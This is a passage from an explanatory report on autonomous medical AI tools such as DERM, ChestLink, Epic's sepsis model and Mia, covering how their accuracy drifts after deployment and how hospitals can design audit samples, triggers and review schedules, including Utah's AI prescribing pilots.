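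NICE cites an estimate that a second read could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, catching three of every five cancers that DERM missed. But dermatologists are scarce, and Skin Analytics calculates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. An evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research group in south-east England, found that hospital use of DERM returned £1.70 for every £1 spent, and that this could rise to £2.00 without the second read. In primary care, however, the return could fall from £1.10 to £1.00.

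The time saved may also be smaller than it seems. Clinical experts told NICE that many patients who leave the urgent pathway still have a skin condition that needs treatment, so they may join the routine queue. Others may distrust an all-clear from software and go back to their GP.

Referring uncertain cases to a specialist protects patients only if the tool or its operator recognises those cases. All three products refer some patients by design, and ChestLink refers nearly all. But version A of DERM labelled three rare cancers benign. Two were small deposits of melanoma beneath the skin that had not changed its surface. A later investigation concluded that they had not been suitable for the service. DERM could not detect what made them unsuitable, so the safeguard depended on the staff who took the photographs. DERM mislabelled the third, a lymphoma, even though it was visible on the skin.

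### The radiologists' letter of 2020 and their position now

In 2020 the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) rejected most of this argument for radiology. After an FDA workshop on AI in imaging, their chairs wrote to the agency that autonomous algorithms "should not be implemented at this time". The letter, described in Ridley's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, covered software that identifies normal scans, as ChestLink does, and software that rules out critical diseases.

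The chairs doubted that algorithms were accurate enough, because hospitals use different scanners and settings, and published research suggested that algorithms often performed poorly on varied groups of patients. They wanted proof that software would be as safe as the physicians it replaced, and as good at using a patient's context and noticing secondary findings. They also saw no established way to ensure that an algorithm kept working well. They asked the FDA to delay a regulatory route for autonomous tools until supervised ones were in wider use with documented results.

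In the Danish study, ChestLink missed few abnormalities at hospitals that had not developed it, which answers part of the first objection. The study covered X-rays from a single month, so the objection about performance over time remains.

The chairs made an exception in the letter, supporting autonomous software that looks for undiagnosed chronic conditions, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans taken for other reasons and sends the results to the patient's care team. Radiologists often notice these conditions, but the findings get overlooked in their reports. If the software misses one, the patient is usually no worse off than before, although a false alarm could still lead to unnecessary tests.

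Both organisations had asked the FDA to wait, but they have since become more open to autonomy under certain conditions. In January 2024 they joined three other radiology societies in the statement on buying and monitoring AI, which calls for a simple way to switch autonomous tools off. According to Imaging Technology News (2024), the statement also suggests how to assess whether a tool is suitable for "possible autonomous function". The statement does not endorse any particular product.

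More recently, the ACR has focused on how hospitals manage AI. The Cancer Letter's *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter* reports that the ACR's council approved its first practice parameter for imaging AI, a formal policy statement, at its 2026 annual meeting. In December 2026, the ACR launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how radiology departments govern, deploy and monitor their AI tools, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). Accreditation could help with the 2020 objection about performance over time if departments measure how often their tools are wrong, rather than just having a policy to do so.

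## Why an autonomous tool still needs human review

In their 2020 letter to the FDA, the American radiologists saw no established way to ensure that an algorithm kept working well. Even a locked tool, which stays the same until its maker updates it, can become less accurate. The maker tested it on a limited number of patients under the conditions of the time, and scanners, patients and working habits then change. If no clinician reads the individual cases, nobody sees the errors as they occur, and they accumulate until someone looks. People therefore need to review the tool's performance from time to time, even if nobody checks its results before they go out.

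This argument depends on conditions changing often and substantially enough to matter, not on the tool being poor or clinicians being better.

### Limited evidence from the past

LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye-screening tool, had a sensitivity of 87.2% in its trial. Because the trial included only 198 affected people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 91%. A clinic that installs the tool cannot know where in that range the tool's sensitivity falls, even if the clinic's patients and photographs closely resemble those in the trial.

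A much larger sample can still be a poor guide to other hospitals. The American medical records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, the program with many false alerts mentioned earlier, in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*, Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Clinicians decide what to do about its alerts, so the model is not autonomous. But it raises no alert when it misses a case, so its misses are almost as hard to notice as an autonomous tool's.

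Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reports that the model achieved 0.63, while Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites a sensitivity of 33% for hospital inpatients at the standard alert setting, meaning the model flagged about a third of those who developed sepsis.

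Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors or patients. A model that does well against its maker's reference standard can therefore still do badly against the hospital's.

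Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The model may have performed badly at Michigan from the first day rather than deteriorated over time, and the hospital could find out only by checking it against its own patients.

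In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which a hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The new version did better than the original at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that borrowed the higher setting could miss many more patients than it expected. Even with the right setting for each site, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

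How researchers count alerts also affects the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they judged each stay by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, according to whether sepsis began in the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what a ward nurse experiences, though its results depend on the choice of eight hours.

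A review protects patients only if someone acts on its findings. The University of Michigan relied on the first version for alerts until late 2024, more than three years after its own researchers had published their test. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### A software upgrade in Aberdeen

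A tool can pass a local test and then go wrong because of something else at the site. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, cite an example from north-east Scotland. In a 2023 study, de Vries and colleagues ran Mia, a program from the London company Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screening examinations from April 2016 to March 2019. Because the examinations were in the past, Mia's output did not affect any woman's care, and the researchers already knew who had been diagnosed with cancer.

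Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 and recommends a recall if the score reaches a threshold. The screening service had five X-ray machines of the same model, on which nobody had evaluated Mia. At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%.

Kheiron used a sample of the examinations to calculate a threshold for the site, and this exposed another problem. Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the machines, on a different date for each. Mia had not changed, but the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to the machine's own software.

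| Monthly recall rate | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, with one threshold for the site | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

The upgrades are a convincing explanation for the jump because the four machines changed on separate dates, each matching an upgrade. A difference in the women attending might have explained a jump on all four machines at once, but it is very unlikely to have coincided with four separate upgrades. The human readers' sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. Mackenzie and colleagues say the upgrade altered the sharpness of the images in a way that people could hardly see, so a radiologist might have read every mammogram without suspecting anything.

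Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0% with one threshold for the old machine software and another for the new. Mia would have found 277 of 303 cancers that the service had detected, compared with 261 for the first reader. But British screening standards call for a recall rate below 9%, and Kheiron recommends using Mia with human readers. To reset the threshold, the researchers also had to give Kheiron 35 extra cases because the service had screened so few women with cancer since the upgrade.

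The study covered one AI product at one screening service, so it cannot show how often an upgrade has such a large effect. But mammography machines often differ in software and settings, which could affect an AI tool. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems and found seven models, each with two to seven software versions in use. Some Siemens machines used 80% of the standard X-ray dose and others 150%. Among 26 Hologic machines followed from 2011 to 2024, one software version was used for ten years, while others were used for only a year or two. The audit did not measure whether these differences affected any AI tool, but it does show that a hospital cannot assume its images still resemble those in the maker's test set, which may be several years old.

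### Drift in other tools

Google's mammography software had a similar problem with its threshold. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first tested it on 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. Its sensitivity, counting cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. In 2023 the team installed the software at 12 sites in London, where it ran in the background without affecting care.

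The team had chosen the initial threshold using data from 2016. At the two screening services that ran the sites, the software recommended recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team adjusted the threshold, and the software's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUC had stayed at 0.98, as on the older mammograms, so it still ranked women by their likelihood of cancer equally well, but the initial threshold led it to recommend too many recalls.

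The mix of patients a hospital treats can change much faster than its equipment. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from Epic's original sepsis model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Between the third week before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and the third week after, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Some of the extra alerts may therefore have been correct, but the researchers did not measure accuracy. Either way, a hospital that had planned its staffing around the old number of alerts had more to review than it had planned for.

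Slower changes are harder to document because someone has to keep measuring. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation. Nobody had retrained or adjusted the systems, yet the performance of all four diverged from their pre-deployment test results. Calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, often drifted before any change was detectable in how well the system ranked patients. For example, a model might still rank patients correctly but give a 20% risk to a group of whom only 10% become ill. The decline was more closely associated with changes in how staff recorded data and how quickly the data reached the system than with changes in the patients.

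The study covers only four systems, all at one organisation, and does not name them. Tools do not inevitably deteriorate. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against misreading a well-known result in which performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many clinical tools will get worse. Researchers may also be more likely to write about a tool that went wrong. The evidence shows that a locked tool can lose accuracy in ordinary use, but not how often a typical one does.

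### Hidden errors and the cost of delay

In Aberdeen and London, researchers could compare the software with human readers' recall rates. A hospital that lets software report alone loses this comparison. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that discrepancy audits, a traditional check on radiologists' reports, are no longer available once radiologists stop reporting the X-rays. Few departments have an established substitute. Ten of the radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* were not monitoring their AI at all, though often because they had not yet put it into wide use. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint paper by five radiology societies, concludes that the need for monitoring is greater for autonomous AI.

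Suppose an autonomous tool handles 2,000 patients a week, 5% of whom have the disease. At a sensitivity of 90%, it misses 10 of the 100 ill patients each week. Then a scanner upgrade reduces its sensitivity to 80%, and it misses 20. Nobody notices the 10 extra weekly misses, so they continue until an audit.

If the fall is equally likely to happen at any time between two audits, it goes undetected for half the interval on average. The expected number of extra misses is therefore

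N × p × d × T/2

where N is the number of patients a week, p is the prevalence, d is the drop in sensitivity and T is the number of weeks between audits. For a yearly audit, this is 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 26 = 260.

| Audit interval | Average delay | Average extra misses | Extra misses if the fall comes just after an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 26 weeks | 260 | 520 |
| Quarterly | 6.5 weeks | 65 | 130 |
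| Monthly | 2.2 weeks | 22 | 43 |
| Weekly | 0.5 weeks | 5 | 10 |

Moving from yearly to monthly audits prevents about 238 missed diagnoses each time such a fall occurs. Moving from monthly to weekly prevents only 17 more, which may not justify the extra work. If a fall of this size happened once every five years, monthly audits would prevent about 48 more misses a year than yearly audits. Some missed patients return in time for treatment and avoid lasting harm, so a hospital would have to weigh the harm prevented against the cost of the audits.

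The table optimistically assumes that an audit detects the fall at once. A small sample may contain too few ill patients to reveal it, and the hospital may also learn late which patients were ill. A four-week delay adds 40 misses under either schedule, raising the average to 300 for yearly audits and 62 for monthly ones. A two-year delay, which is possible for cancers missed at breast screening, adds 1,040 misses however often the hospital audits. In that case the hospital would gain more from a faster reference standard, such as a panel of experts who reread some of the cleared scans, than from more frequent audits.

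The calculation also shows why the same error can do more damage in software than in a person. A radiologist whose eyesight deteriorates misses disease only among their own patients, and colleagues may notice. If a hospital network runs one tool at ten sites of this size and installs the same upgrade at all of them, it has 100 extra misses a week.

### Objections to regular review

Locked software does not change, which is a good reason to review a tool less often when its inputs are also stable and closely controlled. Software that releases routine blood results nearly meets this condition because the laboratory regularly runs control samples. Image analysis is much further from meeting it, as the upgrade in Aberdeen showed. Locking a tool also preserves any error that was there from the start, as would have happened if the Epic model was already unsuited to Michigan's patients when the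 hospital installed it.

When a tool is more accurate than its reviewers, having them check every case can add more errors than it removes. This is a strong objection to case review but a much weaker one to system review, because an auditor can check the tool against biopsies, later diagnoses or the combined verdict of several experts, and does not have to outperform it on any single case. Google's mammography software was more sensitive than the first human reader but still had the wrong threshold in London. The objection does apply to an audit if the only available reference standard is one clinician's opinion, because the audit may then count the clinician's mistakes as the tool's.

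Automatic monitoring is a more serious alternative to human review. Software can count a tool's outputs every day, far more often than a hospital could audit them. A simple count would have caught the jump in recalls in Aberdeen. Kopanitsa found that missing or late data gave early warning of trouble, while checks based on patients' outcomes lagged. Automatic monitoring is probably better than periodic human review for missing data and abrupt changes in inputs, if someone responds to the alarm.

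A gradual or moderate loss of sensitivity is harder to detect from the tool's output alone. In the example of 2,000 patients a week, if specificity stays at 90%, the tool would flag 280 patients a week before the fall in sensitivity and 270 afterwards. Chance typically moves the weekly total by about 15 in either direction. The difference might become clear over several months, but a small decline in prevalence, from 5% to about 4.4%, would reduce flags by the same amount even if sensitivity had not changed. To distinguish the two causes, someone has to find out whether patients the tool cleared were ill. In London, Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week variation in both the software's and the readers' results, and warned that this makes drift difficult to detect when disease is rare.

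Finally, complaints often reveal a failing tool when its errors are frequent and create work for staff. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 patient, after nurses reported getting too many. If a screening programme suddenly recalled nearly half of the women it screened, its clinics would notice within days. For these errors, a quick way for staff to report problems may work better than a monthly audit.

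Missed disease produces few complaints, because patients the tool clears believe they are well, and the doctors who eventually diagnose them may never learn that software cleared the first scan. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* argues that adverse event reports are unlikely to be enough, partly because people rarely file them for medical devices. At Michigan, nurses could see the excess alerts, but finding that the same model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis took a study of 38,000 hospital stays.

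## Sporadic oversight and the design of quality assurance samples

Few hospitals can study 38,000 stays whenever they want to know whether a tool still works, so most check a smaller set of cases, called an audit sample. This is part of quality assurance, the routine work of confirming that a service meets its standard. If a hospital chooses the sample badly, auditors can keep finding nothing wrong while the tool misses twice as many patients as is acceptable.

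### What the audit has to find

Suppose the screening clinic described earlier sees 10,000 patients a month and the tool works alone. Each month the tool clears 8,920 people, still including 10 of the 100 who have the disease.

The hospital first has to decide which failure its auditors should look for, because auditors who look for "errors" in general tend to fill their report with trivial ones. In this clinic the failure is missed disease, so the auditors should spend most of their time on the people the tool cleared. For a triage tool it would be a long wait, and for software that drafts reports it might be an invented finding.

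The hospital then chooses the smallest change worth detecting, which is a clinical rather than a statistical judgement. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the clinic would miss ten more patients a month, and most hospitals would want to act on that. A fall to 89% would mean one more. Halving the change the hospital wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of cases it has to check, so an audit can't catch every change.

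The hospital also needs a local baseline, because the maker's 90% may never have been true there. Staff can measure one by first running the tool in the background, as Google's team did in London. Poursoltan and colleagues call this silent deployment.

### The rule of three

Suppose auditors check n cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest error rate reasonably compatible with the result, called the upper 95% limit. When p is small, this limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The limit is about 3% for an error-free sample of 100 cases and about 0.6% for one of 500. If the auditors find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

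An error rate of 0.6% among the clinic's roughly 8,900 cleared patients would mean about 53 missed cases a month, out of 100 people with the disease. A hospital that checks 500 random negatives and finds no errors therefore cannot rule out that the tool misses half of all cases.

The rule only works if n counts the cases where the error could have happened. Among 500 consecutive patients in this clinic, about five have the disease. If the tool finds all five, its sensitivity could still be as low as 55%.

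### Which cases to draw

The obvious audit design, a random check of 500 cleared patients each month, can hardly detect a fall in the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 80%, even if the auditors recognise every miss in the sample. At 90% sensitivity, the sample would contain about 0.6 misses on average, and the auditors would find none in 57% of months. At 80%, the tool would miss twice as many patients, but the sample would still contain only about 1.1 misses on average, and the auditors would find none in 33% of months.

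A better design uses the tool's scores. Most tools of this kind calculate a score for each patient and clear everyone below a threshold, and many of the patients they wrongly clear fall just below it. Suppose the highest-scoring tenth of negatives, 892 people, contains 70% of the misses. Auditors who check 500 of these people should find about 3.9 misses if the tool's sensitivity is 90% and 7.8 if it is 80%. This takes the same work as checking a random 500 of all negatives, but each check is seven times as likely to find a miss.

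This is a form of stratified sampling, which divides a population into groups that do not overlap and samples each at a chosen rate. *AAPM Task Group Report 273*, written by Hadjiiski, Cha and colleagues for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, recommends it for assembling training data when disease is rare, citing screening mammography, where only 0.5% of examinations yield a cancer. The report prefers consecutive cases from several sites where practical, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from cases chosen for convenience. An audit of scans that colleagues remember as interesting does not support broad conclusions either.

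Some products show only "normal" or "abnormal" and hide the score. A hospital could ask in its contract for access to the scores, or enrich the sample in other ways, such as with blurred images or patients who came back within three months.

The auditors still have to draw some cases at random from the other nine-tenths of negatives, because an enriched sample catches disease that scored just below the tool's threshold but misses disease that scored far below it. Errors like the three rare cancers that DERM labelled benign, two of them beneath the skin, may not score near the threshold. A change in the tool's surroundings can also alter the scores of missed cases. Suppose a scanner upgrade lowered sensitivity to 80% and gave more of the missed patients low scores, so that the top tenth held only 35% of them. The 500 enriched checks would then find 3.9 misses on average, the same as in a normal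 month, even though the tool missed twice as many people.

### Weighting the results

When auditors check a larger share of some groups than of others, they have to weight the misses they find before adding them up. Each miss's weight is the number of patients in its group divided by the number checked, so that it also represents the patients nobody checked.

Suppose the auditors check 400 of the 892 high-scoring negatives and 100 of the other 8,028. They find three misses in the high-scoring group and none elsewhere. Each of the three stands for 892/400, or 2.23, patients, which gives an estimate of 6.7 misses. With 90 correct flags, the estimated sensitivity is 90/96.7, or 93%. Ignoring the weights and scaling three misses in 500 checks up to all 8,920 negatives would give 54 misses and a sensitivity of 63%.

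Each check in the random part carries a far heavier weight. One miss among its 100 checks would represent 80 patients and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 51%. That estimate would be far too imprecise to publish, but it would be a good reason to investigate further. If the scores still sort patients as they did before, a miss should occur there in only about one month in 27.

If 100 checks in the random part of the sample find no misses, the rule of three means there could still be up to about 240 misses among 8,028 people, which is more than the number of ill patients in the whole clinic. Twelve months without a miss lower that limit to about 20 a month. A single month's random checks can therefore detect only a gross failure of the scores, and the hospital has to pool a year of them before it can draw any conclusions about sensitivity.

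### Checking only the positives

Many hospitals already have a reference standard for the patients a tool flags, because those patients go on to have a biopsy or another test. Sensitivity calculated from these records suffers from verification bias, which arises when a tool's output affects who gets the definitive test.

In the clinic, suppose all 1,080 flagged patients have the test, and so do a tenth of the cleared patients, for unrelated reasons. The records then look like this:

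| | True figure | Figure from tested patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 91 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 98.9% |
| Healthy patients cleared | 8,910 of 9,900 | 891 of 1,881 |
| Specificity | 90% | 47.4% |

Sensitivity looks nearly perfect because nine of the ten misses never had the test, and specificity looks very low because most of the healthy people the tool cleared are absent from the records. The bias also hides deterioration. If true sensitivity fell to 80%, few people would notice, because the figure from tested patients would only fall from 98.9% to 97.6%.

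If the tenth of cleared patients who are tested is a random sample, weighting corrects the bias, because each tested patient stands for ten. In practice, doctors test cleared patients who have symptoms or a worrying family history. These patients are more likely to be ill, but nobody knows by how much, so the correct weight is unknown. A few hundred tests on cleared patients whom the hospital selected itself are therefore more useful than thousands that doctors ordered for their own reasons.

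A hospital can use its records of flagged patients to track cheaply how many flags are correct, but that figure is not evidence about disease the AI missed.

### Who judges, and against what

Auditors should not know what the tool decided, for the same reasons that doctors are poor at catching its errors in ordinary work. If the sample contains only cases the tool called negative, auditors will soon work that out, even if the tool's answer is hidden on each case. The organiser can prevent this by mixing in patients the tool flagged, including some with confirmed disease.

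The organiser can also use those extra cases to measure how many cancers the auditors find. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, unaided readers found 71% of the cancers that the software had missed. Equally good auditors would find 2.8 of the 3.9 misses expected in the enriched sample at 90% sensitivity, and 5.6 of the 7.8 expected at 80%. The confirmed cases that the organiser adds should include difficult ones, since missed cancers are usually harder to see than average.

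Auditors also suspect disease where there is none. A reader who does this in 3% of healthy people will raise about 15 false suspicions in 500 negatives, compared with four real misses. A single reader's opinion therefore cannot serve as the reference standard, however experienced the reader. In a workable routine, one reader screens the sample and two others independently judge every case the first reader doubts. If the panel agrees, the hospital invites the patient back for a definitive test, which it owes the patient regardless of the audit.

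The panel sees only the cases that the first reader doubts. If that reader and the tool both miss an abnormality, nobody reviews the case again. A hospital therefore also needs to link the records of cleared patients to later diagnoses, perhaps through a cancer registry. This is slow, but it can identify missed cases without relying on another reading of the images.

Tools that predict an event need extra care, because treatment can change the outcome. If software warns of a dangerous infection, the nurses act, and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a tool's measured performance can therefore fall even while patients benefit. Auditors might judge whether the warning was reasonable on the evidence at the time, or the hospital might compare patients' outcomes with and without the tool.

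### How often to check and when to act

Before the first audit, the hospital should write down which results will trigger action. Otherwise the people who run the tool will decide what counts as a bad result after they have seen the figures, and they will usually find a reason to delay acting.

The trigger has to balance false alarms against missed alarms. Each trigger in the table below keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every miss and that misses are rare, independent events.

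| Sample of cleared patients | Misses expected at 90% sensitivity | Misses expected at 80% | Trigger | Chance of catching the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random, one month | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3 or more | 10% |
| 500 enriched, one month | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8 or more | 52% |
| 1,500 random, three months | 1.7 | 3.4 | 5 or more | 25% |
| 1,500 enriched, three months | 11.8 | 23.5 | 19 or more | 85% |

A purely random audit would need about 10,500 checks to match the last row, which is more than all the negatives in a month. A hospital that insists on random samples for a rare disease therefore has to choose between an audit too large to be practical and one that rarely works.

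The sampling interval follows from the same table. It makes sense to draw cases monthly, so that a collapse shows up quickly, and to judge modest declines on the three-month total. Checking more often produces more false alarms. With a 5% risk each month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 46%. Control charts, which are designed for repeated measurements, handle this better.

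A hospital can tolerate some false alarms if the first response to them takes little work. In this clinic, eight misses in a month might lead the auditors to check the remaining 392 high-scoring negatives, where they should find about three more misses if sensitivity is still 90% and six if it is 80%. Twelve or more misses in a month would occur by chance in fewer than one healthy month in 1,000. That result could require the clinical lead to reinstate a doctor's review of every cleared case the same day. Poursoltan and colleagues list milder measures for tools that act first, such as auditing more often, narrowing what the tool may do or changing the rules for when it refers a case to a person.

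### Cervical smears: a rule from 1988 and a machine from 1998

American laboratories have done this kind of audit for decades. A cytotechnologist, a technician trained to examine cells, searches each cervical smear for a few abnormal cells among tens of thousands of normal ones. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that overworked staff at some laboratories were missing cancers. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments the next year.

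Under the resulting federal regulations, a senior member of staff must re-screen at least 10% of the cases that each cytotechnologist has called negative. These must include both random cases and cases from women with a high probability of cervical cancer, so the sample combines random and enriched sampling. The laboratory must finish re-screening a case before it reports the result, so it can correct any miss it finds before the patient is harmed.

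The rule leaves most missed cases undetected. Suppose a cytotechnologist calls 9,500 smears negative in a year, and 50 of them contain abnormal cells. A random tenth would include five of the 50, so even a flawless re-screener would leave 45 women with the wrong result. If a colleague missed twice as many, a full year's sample would contain ten errors instead of five. The re-screener also knows that someone has already called the slide negative. British laboratories instead gave every negative slide a second look of a minute or so, which made each check much less thorough but covered every woman with a negative result.

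A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set a sample size, because the precision of an estimate depends on how many cases people check and hardly at all on their share of the total. A busy laboratory that re-screens 10% of its cases may learn a great deal about its staff, while a small one learns almost nothing.

Under American regulations, when a smear shows a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine any negative slides it still has from that woman from the previous five years. Because this audit starts from the disease, it will find misses that would not have been drawn in a sample.

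In 1995 the FDA approved NeoPath's AutoPap machine to select negative slides for people to re-screen. In 1998 it approved AutoPap for initial screening as well. The machine scored every slide, and a laboratory could file the lowest-scoring slides, up to a quarter of the total, as negative without human review. People screened the rest. The machine then selected at least 15% of slides for a second human review, favouring those with high scores. In today's terms, AutoPap was a rule-out tool with an enriched audit, about 24 years before ChestLink received its European certificate.

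AutoPap's audit, however, checked the work of cytotechnologists by re-examining slides they had called negative. The slides that the machine had released on its own were the least likely to be re-examined. If the machine gave a slide with cancer a very low score, the laboratory would probably discover the error only when the woman's next smear was abnormal and someone took the old slide out of storage. A hospital using a rule-out tool today can avoid this gap by auditing a sample of the cases the tool calls negative.

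### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing AI that prescribes medicines, and the state is reducing human review in stages. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree that regulators will not enforce particular licensing rules against a company for a limited time. Two of these agreements set out how human review should decrease.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms under which Doctronic's software renews existing prescriptions. Despite the word "draft", it carries signatures from October 2025. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, and then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers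 the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine or renew a controlled substance.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse referred cases every quarter and examine the system's overall performance once a year.

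The second agreement covers Nolla Health, whose app issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians review a sample once a week. The app treats only adults and chooses from a fixed set of creams and other topical treatments.

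The rule of three shows what each stage could establish if the reviewers found no serious errors. The last column gives the chance that they would find none if the software made a serious error once in every 1,000 patients.

| Stage | Patients | Highest error rate compatible with a clean record | Chance of a clean record at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolla, approval beforehand | 100 | 3% | 90% |
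| Doctronic, approval beforehand | 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| Nolla, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| Doctronic, review afterwards | 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |

One hundred cases without an error would show little more than that the app was not grossly unsafe. That may be enough to move acne creams to the next stage, since the usual harm is irritated skin and physicians would still see every case within a day. Doctronic's list of medicines raises more concern because, besides vitamin D, it includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, which treats disturbed heart rhythm. If 50,000 people used the service, an error rate of 0.3% would affect 150 of them.

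A monthly sample of 5% to 10% also treats all these medicines alike. If physicians drew it at random, they would spend most of their time on renewals where a mistake would hardly matter. They would do better to review every renewal of the riskiest medicines and a few per cent of the others.

Neither agreement's schedule would be much of a safeguard if a company moved to the next stage simply because enough patients had passed through. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of its agreement, names benchmarks for each stage, including how often physicians agree with the software and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician, but it sets no figure that the software must reach on any of them. Still, Doctronic must report its benchmark results, complaints and any harm it learns of, and the Office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

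Agreement with physicians is a weak measure. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its app's recommendations. If physicians agreed with 96 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could be from about 90% to 99%, and the four disagreements could be differences of preference or serious mistakes. Doctronic cited as evidence a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but its chief executive co-wrote the study, and renewing a prescription is a different task. In both pilots, the reviewing physicians work for or with the company, and Doctronic's process does not require its reviewers to reach their own decision before they see the software's.

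The Utah Medical Board (2026) recommended immediately suspending the Doctronic pilot. It argued that each refill requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) noted in reply that a physician was still reviewing every refill.

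That addressed the worry about the patients treated so far, but not the slower harm the board described, which someone reviewing a single renewal a few days later could not see. To find it, the state would need to sample patients whose prescriptions the software had renewed several times and check whether a doctor would have changed their treatment.

After about three months of live use, Doctronic was still in its first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had graded each disagreement between its software and the physicians by the risk to the patient, and none was worse than "minor-to-moderate". These grades are much more useful than a rate of agreement alone. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, and thought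 it too early to draw firm conclusions about performance.

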